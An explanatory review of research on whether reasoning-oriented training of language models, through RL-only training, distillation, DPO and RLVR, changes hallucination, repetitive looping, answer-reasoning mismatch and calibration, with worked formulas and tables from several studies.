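Yao and colleagues could have run a better test by comparing the distilled Qwen3 models with their base models at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The Qwen team used the same two-phase method at all three sizes, so the comparison would have shown whether the loss of accuracy shrinks as the model grows, with the developer and recipe held constant. Yao and colleagues say that only the 14-billion-parameter model had a released counterpart, but Qwen has also published the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models.

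### How later researchers have used the results

Yao and colleagues acknowledge most of the general problem. They could not afford to run the training themselves, and they call for studies that control the training data, the number of updates and other settings. Yet they conclude more confidently that RL-only training and fine-tuning alone are the main causes of hallucination in reasoning models. They support this with further analyses of repeated reasoning, confidence and changes to the weights, but these use the same released models, so the same differences between the models affect the results.

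The paper does not seem to have been revised or peer-reviewed. In November 2025, the computer science bibliography DBLP listed only the May preprint by Yao and colleagues. Nobody appears to have repeated the twelve comparisons directly. The closest thing to a replication is that the paper's results for R1 and V3 agree with DeepSeek's, which covers one pair and one of the two tests.

Surveys have drawn different lessons from the study. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, which leaves out the four full-pipeline models, all of which improved. Hu and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original study, report the difference between recipes and describe the full-pipeline result as disputed. They contrast it with *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*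 (Li and Ng, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, and add that the increase often occurs even after earlier fine-tuning.

### A matched test

The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) sets a stricter standard of evidence. It argues that to establish that better reasoning lowers factual accuracy, a study must show that one specified change both improves reasoning and reduces factual reliability.

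They write the change in reasoning ability as ΔR and the change in factual reliability as ΔF, each measured as the score with the change minus the score without it. The study must find that

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that would matter. The researchers have to choose these before they see the results. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to exclude gains and losses below the thresholds.

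For example, suppose that reinforcement learning raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60% and lowers its TriviaQA score from 50% to 47%. If the thresholds are 5 points for the gain and 2 points for the loss, both estimates pass. But if the true loss on TriviaQA could plausibly be from 1 to 5 points, the study fails, because a 1-point loss would be below the threshold.

The two models must also be matched. In a study of training, they must start from the same base and differ only in the change under study. In a study of how a model is used, such as turning its thinking on or off, the weights and other settings must stay the same. Both kinds of study need the same questions and grader for both models.

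Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this test, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches. None passed, even without the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty. The twelve-model comparison failed because data, rewards and training algorithms all varied together, and because it had no separate measure of how much each model's reasoning had improved.

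Other studies failed for different reasons. One compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, some answers went from right to wrong, but more were correct overall. The prompts and sampling settings also differed between the modes. Another study held the model fixed and found that traces containing a wrong fact more often ended in wrong answers. But it only observed the wrong facts and did not insert them, so hard questions might have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers.

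The "none of 58" result doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. Yu and colleagues say that failing the test leaves the question unresolved. Many of the studies were not designed to pass it, and a study that found a real increase in factual errors could still fail because it did not measure reasoning. Because only one outcome can pass, a perfectly matched study in which reasoning and factual accuracy both improved would also fail, so the audit can't show whether harm or benefit is more common.

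Yang and colleagues ran one experiment that compares two training methods from the same starting point. They took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had finished off-policy distillation and continued its training with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 and its MMLU-Redux score from 86.4 to 86.9. On-policy distillation raised them to 74.4 and 88.3 in about a tenth of the computing time. Neither method shows a trade-off between the two scores in this experiment. However, MMLU-Redux is a weak test of hallucination because a model can often reason its way to the right option, and the team did not report SimpleQA or TriviaQA scores for this experiment.

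Among the twelve pairs, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero may be the best candidate for showing a real trade-off. Xiaomi trained it directly from a base model that is also public, and a loss of 30 points would exceed any reasonable threshold. Both models still need a mathematics test and a factual test, run with the same prompts and settings. Anyone with a suitable computer could run these tests without training anything. The results would show whether Xiaomi's reinforcement learning as a whole made the model less factual, but identifying which part was responsible would take new training runs.

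## Repeated flawed reasoning and answers that contradict the reasoning

Accuracy scores don't show what went wrong in individual answers, so Yao and colleagues examined the text of wrong answers and identified two patterns. In *flaw repetition*, a model repeats the same mistaken line of thought in different words. In a *think-answer mismatch*, a model's final answer differs from the conclusion in its reasoning trace.

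The paper's example of flaw repetition comes from DeepMath-Zero, one of the RL-only models. The model was asked what Daemon Targaryen says to Rhaenyra about living in fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*. It wrote a false quotation beginning "Life is a game of fear", then kept rewriting it with small changes and never gave an answer. This is closer to a plain loop than to the definition of flaw repetition, since the model never tried a second route to the answer.

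The mismatch example comes from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. In its trace, the model chose Freddie Keppard, adding that it was not entirely confident, but its final answer was Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, so by their account the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band, so the final answer would have been wrong even if it had matched the trace.

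### Rates in three models

To measure how common the two patterns are, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge the wrong answers of one model from each recipe. The figures are percentages of each model's wrong answers.

| Recipe | Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | GLM-Z1-32B | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
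| RL-only training | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

DeepMath-Zero showed both patterns about three to four times as often as GLM-Z1-32B. The distilled model also repeated flawed reasoning more often than GLM-Z1-32B, and on TriviaQA it had the highest repetition rate of the three models. Its mismatch rate was low on both tests, even though the example of a mismatch came from this model.

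Each recipe is represented by only one model, so these differences could easily come from something else. DeepMath-Zero has about 7 billion parameters and GLM-Z1-32B has 32 billion, and small models may repeat themselves more however they are trained. The distilled model's size is unclear because Yao and colleagues label it 7B in their table of rates and 32B in the text. The 7B label is probably a mistake, since they report accuracy only for the 32B model, but the discrepancy matters if repetition depends on size.

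The paper also does not include the instructions given to Qwen3-32B as a judge or report any human check of its verdicts. A mismatch rate of 1.0% on SimpleQA is about 40 answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in a hundred could account for all of them. Judge error is less likely to explain DeepMath-Zero's 4.6% rate.

Yao and colleagues found neither repeated flawed reasoning nor answers that contradict the reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B, the counterparts of DeepMath-Zero and the distilled 32B model. I would expect this whatever effect training has, because these models mostly answer in a few words and have no long reasoning trace to repeat or contradict.

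### How much of the lost accuracy they could explain

DeepMath-Zero failed to answer 65.6% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, and its accuracy was 20.1 points below its starting model's. If no answer showed both repeated flawed reasoning and a contradiction between reasoning and answer, then 19.0% of the failures (14.7% + 4.3%) showed one of the two patterns, or about 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, the two patterns would explain only about three fifths of the drop in accuracy.

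That assumption is generous, since Qwen2.5-7B answered 54.5% of the questions correctly. If the affected questions were of ordinary difficulty, removing the two patterns would recover about 6.8 points, a third of the drop.

The same calculation for all three models gives the following upper limits. It assumes that the distilled model is the 32B version.

| Model | Test | Not answered correctly (%) | Questions with either pattern (per 100, at most) | Change in accuracy (points) |
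|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SimpleQA | 91.0 | 6.0 | +0.6 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | TriviaQA | 29.2 | 2.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepMath-Zero | SimpleQA | 94.1 | 21.1 | +0.6 |
| DeepMath-Zero | TriviaQA | 65.6 | 12.5 | −20.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SimpleQA | 92.6 | 9.9 | −2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA | 37.0 | 7.3 | −1.1 |

The two patterns are common enough in the distilled model to account for its whole loss of accuracy on both tests. But DeepMath-Zero showed them most often on SimpleQA, where its accuracy rose slightly. Most of those questions were probably too hard for it anyway, so repeating flawed reasoning would not have lowered its accuracy on them. How often a pattern appears in wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it causes.

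Yao and colleagues judged only wrong answers. Comparing them with correct answers would better show whether these patterns cause errors. If 15% of DeepMath-Zero's correct answers also contained repeated reasoning, repetition would look more like a general tendency of the model than a cause of error. Judging only wrong answers also leaves out cases where a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer helps. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out that departing from a trace can improve accuracy when the trace contains a correct intermediate conclusion but ends on a wrong one.

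Some repetitive responses, like the *House of the Dragon* one, are also not hallucinations in the usual sense, because they contain no final answer. If all of DeepMath-Zero's repetitive TriviaQA responses ended this way, its rate of false answers would be at most 56.0%, not 65.6%, with no change in accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model trained with GRPO kept returning to the correct compass direction but never gave a clean final answer. That response would count as wrong in an accuracy score, although the model had found the right direction.

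These data don't show whether removing the repetition would restore the right answer. One could test this by cutting a trace just before the repetition begins, then either making the model answer at once or having the model it was trained from continue the trace. Experiments on correcting individual errors suggest that this might not restore the right answer. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues intervened where a hallucination first entered a trace and found that models often continued the flawed reasoning despite the correction.

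### Why reasoning models loop

Yao and colleagues suggest that RL-only training and distillation both encourage a model to search exhaustively, which traps it in repetitive loops. They also suggest that fine-tuning by itself teaches a model to imitate the look of reflection, but not to search its memory and retry properly. Distilled models do sometimes write "wait" without changing their conclusions, but Yao and colleagues did not test either explanation by training a model.

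The most detailed study of looping is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. This criterion is much stricter than the one for flaw repetition, which also counts the same idea restated in new words.

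At temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, the looping rates were:

| Model | Responses that loop (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

The two OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, and both looped more than their teacher. Within each family, smaller models looped more than larger ones, so it matters whether Yao and colleagues judged a 7B or a 32B model, which is unclear. Most models looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a student loops mainly because it has learned its teacher's behaviour imperfectly, since a perfect copy would loop no more than the teacher.

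They describe two ways in which imperfect learning could cause a loop. The first arises when the next useful step is hard to learn but an easy step, such as restating the problem, is always available. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step with probability 1 − p and the easy one with probability p. If the student cannot tell the useful step from n − 1 others that look equally plausible, the best it can do under cross-entropy training is to give each of the n steps a probability of

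(1 − p) / n

while the easy step keeps its full probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 2, each candidate step gets 0.35 and the student moves on. With n = 5, each gets only 0.14. At temperature 0 the student then restates the problem, arrives back at the same choice, and restates it again.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this looping with a small model trained from scratch to find its way through a simple graph. With five long branches, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts at temperature 0, fewer than the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. It kept returning to the start instead of committing to a branch. The looping almost disappeared with shorter branches, which made the right choice easier to learn.

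The second mechanism does not require a hard step. When several choices are equally good, a student model learns slightly unequal probabilities for them and tends to favour the same choice each time it returns to that point. In another graph experiment, the model's preferred branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The model reached the goal in 44% of attempts at temperature 0 and in about 99% at higher temperatures, where a little randomness broke the pattern.

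A real trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B illustrates flaw repetition better than the *House of the Dragon* example. The model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It set the problem up correctly, then left the last digit out of a sum and concluded that this digit had to be 0. It identified the contradiction and started again, but repeated the same mistake several times.

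Pipis and colleagues cut this trace at the first contradiction and sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. According to a GPT-5 judge, QwQ-32B escaped the contradiction in all 50 and the student in 19. But when they cut the trace much later, after the student had repeated itself many times, QwQ-32B also got stuck in all five of its continuations at temperature 0. The repeated text seems to make escape harder, so removing flaw repetition would probably require intervening early.

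Factual questions could plausibly cause loops in the same way. A model that has narrowed a band's founder down to five musicians it can't tell apart gives each name a low probability, while it can still easily restate the question. However, Pipis and colleagues tested mathematics and graduate-level science questions, not recall.

Their results support a link between distillation and repetition better than one between RL-only training and repetition. They tested no RL-only model. The only pair that differed by some added reinforcement learning, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, looped at nearly the same rate. They argue that reinforcement learning could still cause loops, because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, which may also be hard for it to learn.

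*Agon* (2026) gives a more direct reason. When a reward depends only on the final answer, each restart within a trace is another chance to get it right, and nothing penalises the extra text. Rewarding a correct response that contains restarts makes the model more likely to restart in future. This explains why a model would learn to keep trying better than it explains why the model would keep trying the same thing.

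Temperature could matter too. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, though the students' traces stayed longer than their teacher's. Yao and colleagues ran the distilled models at a temperature of 0.6, but they list no sampling settings for DeepMath-Zero. If they ran it at a low temperature, that setting may have caused some of its repetition, rather than RL-only training.

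### Visible mismatches and hidden reasons

Yao and colleagues suggest that think-answer mismatch arises because RL-only training teaches a model the format of reasoning without tying the answer to it. RL alone can also fail to teach the format. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO alone for 40,000 steps on 7,473 school mathematics problems still produced poorly formatted traces. The researchers had to fine-tune on 50 examples of the right structure before they could analyse its reasoning.

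A reader can spot a visible mismatch by comparing a model's reasoning trace with its answer. This comparison cannot show whether the answer depends on the trace, because a model may settle on an answer before it starts writing and then produce a trace that leads to it. In their survey, Yu and colleagues treat mismatch and dependence as separate questions, and note that only an intervention, such as changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, can settle the question of dependence. They also caution that repetition does not by itself prove that a model is building on an earlier error.

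Two papers on models that take images as well as text provide some direct evidence that reinforcement learning produces visible mismatches between reasoning and answers. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) and *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) both report that GRPO improved accuracy but left some answers inconsistent with the reasoning before them. *GRPO-CARE* reports that in text-only models, by contrast, reasoning improves along with answers, so the finding may not apply to DeepMath-Zero.

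For text models there is a theoretical argument that outcome-only rewards should favour good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) assumes that a correct trace leads to a right answer with probability α, and an incorrect trace with a lower probability β. If a share c of the sampled traces are correct, the average advantage of a correct trace in a large group is

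(1 − c)(α − β) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so GRPO makes correct traces more likely on average, even though it never checks them.

The size of the effect depends on the gap between α and β. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a correct trace has an average advantage of about 1.46. If the answer hardly depends on the trace, with the same c but α = 0.5 and β = 0.45, the advantage is only about 0.08. The argument is therefore strong for models that already rely on their reasoning, but it gives little reason to expect that training will make other models do so.

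Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this reliance directly. They cut each trace after k tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had originally given. They then compared p_k with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

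JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied here to the two outcomes "this answer" and "any other answer". The sum runs over every point where the trace is cut. A score of 0 means the answer was as likely after each partial trace as after the full trace.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. The score fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On the tasks where the model relied least on its trace, training it to answer directly worked about as well.

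They then took eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, before applying RLVR. With 64 traces, the final score was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without fine-tuning. This is the best evidence I know of that a cold start helps the answer follow from the trace. But it doesn't measure hallucination directly, because the tasks were puzzles such as rotating a matrix, and a low score does not mean that the trace and the answer disagree.

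*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to reinforcement learning, finding that RLVR made answers depend more on the reasoning, while distillation did not. The researchers replaced parts of a model's reasoning with random content and checked whether its accuracy fell. Replacing the worked steps that R1 writes after its trace significantly lowered its accuracy on all six tasks tested. Replacing GPT-4's reasoning steps significantly lowered its accuracy on two. But replacing R1's long trace, with the worked steps left in place, had no significant effect on any task.

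These results conflict less than they appear to. R1's dependence on its written steps is compatible with the benefit of a cold start, because R1 went through the full pipeline. The tasks also differ. Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics and logic, where working through the steps often matters. In the experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, reliance on the trace rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A question about who founded a band may need few steps, so training could leave the trace with little influence on the answer.

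Even after a cold start, reinforcement learning does not always strengthen the trace's influence on the answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two models that had already learned from long traces. The traces often became more informative to an outside reader, depending on the training data. They attribute this mainly to narrower responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the trace having a stronger influence on the answer.

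The earlier study by Xiong, Qi and colleagues is closer to factual recall because it included questions about global facts. They edited the conclusion of a reasoning trace and checked whether the final answer followed it. Across six distilled and RL-trained models, the answer often did not follow the edited conclusion, partly because the models kept reasoning after the trace had ended.

They also inserted false steps into traces and measured how often the conclusion responded consistently, by either following the false step or correcting it. Skywork-OR1, which is DeepSeek's distilled 32B Qwen model with reinforcement learning added, scored 68.2% on the factual questions, against 68.0% for the distilled model. On hard science questions, it scored 55.9% against 57.8%. The difference would probably be larger if reinforcement learning after fine-tuning generally restored consistency between a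 trace's steps and its conclusion.

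## Confidence and accuracy before and after each training stage

A wrong answer does less harm when the user can see that the model has low confidence in it. Yao and colleagues therefore also studied *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

### Expected calibration error

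Researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence.

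Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, or 70%. It gives another 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the 100 answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

This figure doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model in the example is overconfident in one bin and slightly underconfident in the other. A low error also doesn't mean that confidence is useful. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has an error of 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

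### Agreement among ten answers

Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and took the most common one as the model's answer. The model's confidence was the share of the ten samples that gave that answer, so seven matching answers meant a confidence of 0.7. They published results for four pairs of models. For the last three, the "before" figure below is the "after" figure minus the reported rise.

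| Recipe | Reasoning model | ECE before | ECE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | GLM-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| RL-only training | DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 | +0.042 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | +0.073 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | +0.015 |

They concluded that the full pipeline improves calibration and that the other recipes corrupt it. "Corrupt" is a strong word for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which ended up almost as well calibrated as GLM-Z1-32B. GLM-Z1-32B's calibration improved while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's worsened, mainly because GLM-Z1-32B's counterpart had the highest calibration error of the four. As with its accuracy, GLM-Z1-32B's improvement may come from ordinary chat training, which its counterpart lacked.

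Sampling settings affect measured confidence more than they affect accuracy. At a lower temperature, a model's samples agree more often, which raises its measured confidence even if its knowledge is the same. The temperatures for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and its counterpart differed only slightly, but the change of 0.015 is also small, so the temperature difference may explain some of it.

DeepMath-Zero's calibration error may have more to do with lower accuracy than with higher confidence. Calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. DeepMath-Zero answered 34.4% of TriviaQA's questions correctly and had an error of 0.156, so on average no more than about half of its samples can have agreed. (The limit is slightly higher if majority voting improved its accuracy.) The model therefore doesn't seem to have become sure of its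 wrong answers. Its accuracy also fell by 20 points, which would worsen calibration even if agreement stayed the same.

### What the probe results show

Yao and colleagues then tested whether the badly calibrated models still held information about their own uncertainty without expressing it. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Its input was the model's *hidden state* at the last token of the question, meaning the numbers the model computes internally at that point. They trained the probe on 80% of the TriviaQA questions and tested it on the rest. They reported that probes did worse on RL-only and distilled models than on their counterparts, and concluded that these models had lost the information.

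The reported probe accuracies are almost identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning model | Probe accuracy, before and after (%) | TriviaQA accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1, 70.8 | 68.1, 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1, 65.1 | 61.1, 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5, 34.4 | 54.5, 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9, 15.5 | 45.4, 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2, 47.2 | 63.2, 47.2 |

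Nine of the ten figures match the model's accuracy to the decimal place. A probe that always predicted "right" would score close to that accuracy, but each score would have less than a one in ten chance of matching it exactly, because the test used only a random fifth of the questions.

The 15.5% score for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is also implausible for a yes-or-no prediction. The model got 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score about 84.5%. The most likely explanation is that accuracy figures ended up in the probe table by mistake.

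No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared. Without valid probe scores, the calibration errors are the only evidence for the claim about hidden states, and they can't show what the hidden states contain because they come from the models' answers.

Some evidence against the claim comes from a different kind of training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Mistral-7B's hidden states, before and after ten rounds of preference training, to separate 2,000 right answers from 2,000 wrong ones. The model had given all of these answers with high confidence. The chance that a probe scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing, went from 0.753 before the training to 0.774 after it at the middle of the network, and from 0.809 to 0.804 near the end. So the hidden states kept the information even though the model's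 confident errors increased. Nobody appears to have repeated this on the models that Yao and colleagues tested.

Scores on yes-or-no predictions are easy to misread when one outcome is more common than the other. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, asked Olmo 2 chat models to judge their own answers to questions on material that was or was not in their training data. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its answers were right 83.8% of the time on academic material from its training data, but only 53.5% of the time on later news. Its answers were right 83.0% of the time on the academic questions and 43.8% on the news, so it would have scored nearly the same on the academic questions by approving every answer. The high academic score is therefore little evidence that the model could judge its own answers, an ability that Ye and colleagues say collapsed on the news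 questions.

### Tülu 3 from base model to RLVR

Comparing finished models can't show which stage of training changed their confidence. Huang and colleagues followed one model through its stages instead. Tülu 3 is an openly documented chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and its developers released a checkpoint after each stage:

1. supervised fine-tuning on about 940,000 examples
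2. *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one
3. RLVR

Each checkpoint answered 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, whose makers generated questions from the database Wikidata. The model always chose its most probable next token. Huang and colleagues defined confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer of T tokens:

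confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T)

For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, this gives 0.949, just below their threshold of 0.95 for a confident answer.

| Stage | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 63 | 4 |
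| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 258 | 8 |
| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 621 | 12 |
| After RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 852 | 13 |

Confident errors increased at every stage and ended up more than 13 times as common as in the base model. Fine-tuning produced the largest relative increase and DPO the largest absolute one. RLVR added another 231 confident errors, an increase of 37%.

Confident right answers also increased at every stage, and by much more than confident wrong ones, though Huang and colleagues emphasize this less. If an application showed users only answers with at least 95% confidence, the base model would answer about 7% of the questions and get 4% of those wrong. The final model would answer 28% and get 13% of those wrong. The final model is more useful at that threshold, but its confidence is less trustworthy.

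The paper's tables give different counts of confident errors for the base model: 63 in the comparison of stages, 38 in the main comparison of base and chat models, and 23 in a breakdown by dataset. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 is less accurate than the base model in the main comparison (45.6% against 55.3%) but more accurate on both datasets in the breakdown. Confident errors increase by more than these discrepancies can explain, but the exact multiple and any conclusion about accuracy are unreliable.

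### Chat templates and answer length

A chat model normally receives a question inside a template that marks who is speaking, and this formatting could raise the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues tested this on three other models by removing the template and counting confident errors.

| Model | Base model | Chat model with template | Chat model without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
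| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their figures don't support that for every model. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The chat models still made four to fourteen times as many confident errors as the base models, so the template doesn't fully explain the increase.

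The control was also imperfect because the chat models' prompts without templates differed from the base models' prompts, although Huang and colleagues describe them as identical. The base models' prompts began with an instruction to answer briefly and two worked examples, while the chat models received only the question. This could have made the chat models' answers longer, which tends to lower confidence under this measure.

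The effect of answer length is clearest in Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B that Huang and colleagues also followed through its training stages. The base model made 186 confident errors and the fine-tuned model only 13. But the fine-tuned model wrote full sentences of about 11 tokens instead of 3, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. Tülu 3's answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, which makes its results easier to interpret.

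These results also have limited relevance to reasoning models, because Tülu 3 answered without a long trace and its fine-tuning was not a cold start on reasoning traces. An average token probability over thousands of tokens of reasoning would mostly measure how predictable the prose was. One could score only the final answer, but the model might give it a high probability just because it had already written the same answer in the trace.

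One pair of models, Qwen3-14B and its base model, appears in both studies. Huang and colleagues found that calibration error rose from 0.066 in the base model to 0.371 in Qwen3-14B, while Yao and colleagues found a rise from 0.110 to 0.183. It is reassuring that calibration error rose under both measures of confidence. The larger rise came from short answers, so this model's overconfidence does not seem to depend on writing a long trace. The difference in size between the two rises means little because the studies used different questions and measures of confidence.

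### Why preference training might raise confidence

Huang and colleagues trace the confident errors mainly to the mathematics of DPO. For a pair of responses, the loss is

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

where Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, compared with where it started. β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The push to increase Δ further is βσ(−βΔ). When βΔ is 0 the push is 0.5β, and when βΔ is 4 it is about 0.018β. It gets weaker but never reaches zero, so a model can keep becoming more certain about a pair even if it has no knowledge of the fact in question.

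To test this, they trained Mistral-7B's chat model on the same preference data for ten rounds, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that limits how strongly training pushes the model. With ordinary DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first round to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the limited version, confident errors fell from 1,591 to 1,559 and accuracy stayed the same.

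The cap clearly helps when training goes on for too long. But after one round, training with and without the cap differed by only 39 errors, and the model had already made 1,615 before the experiment began. The lack of a cap therefore explains little of this model's overconfidence. It may explain more in Tülu 3, where confident errors more than doubled during DPO.

The explanation for RLVR is even weaker. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers discourages a model from keeping several possible answers open, but they did not test this with a training run. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why training on problems with checkable answers would make a model more certain about trivia.

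### Olmo 3 and factual precision

The later training stages look much better in results for another open model. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied fine-tuning data restricted to facts the base model had already learned, but it also tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Each checkpoint wrote 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of subjects from the WildHalu test, such as companies, places and computing. Language models split the responses into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or web search results.

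*Precision* here is the share of claims with support, leaving out refusals. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns.

| Test | Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 1,970 | 77.9 |
| WildHalu | DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 2,310 | 76.6 |
| WildHalu | RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | 1,980 | 78.5 |
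| Biographies | SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,470 | 30.7 |
| Biographies | DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,210 | 45.7 |
| Biographies | RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,520 | 51.8 |

Precision barely changed on WildHalu. In the biographies it rose by 21 points, and the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half.

Much of that improvement came from refusals. After DPO, the model refused to write 200 of the 500 biographies, up from 9. The biographies it did write contained about as many unsupported claims as before (21 each) but nearly twice as many supported ones (17, up from 9). The model was probably refusing to write about obscure people and writing about those it knew better.

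RLVR added only 29 refusals, but the number of unsupported claims fell by about 1,700. The average biography after DPO contained 38 claims, so refusing to write 29 biographies of that length would have removed only about 1,100 unsupported claims, even if every claim in them had been false. The remaining biographies therefore probably improved too, although they also became slightly shorter.

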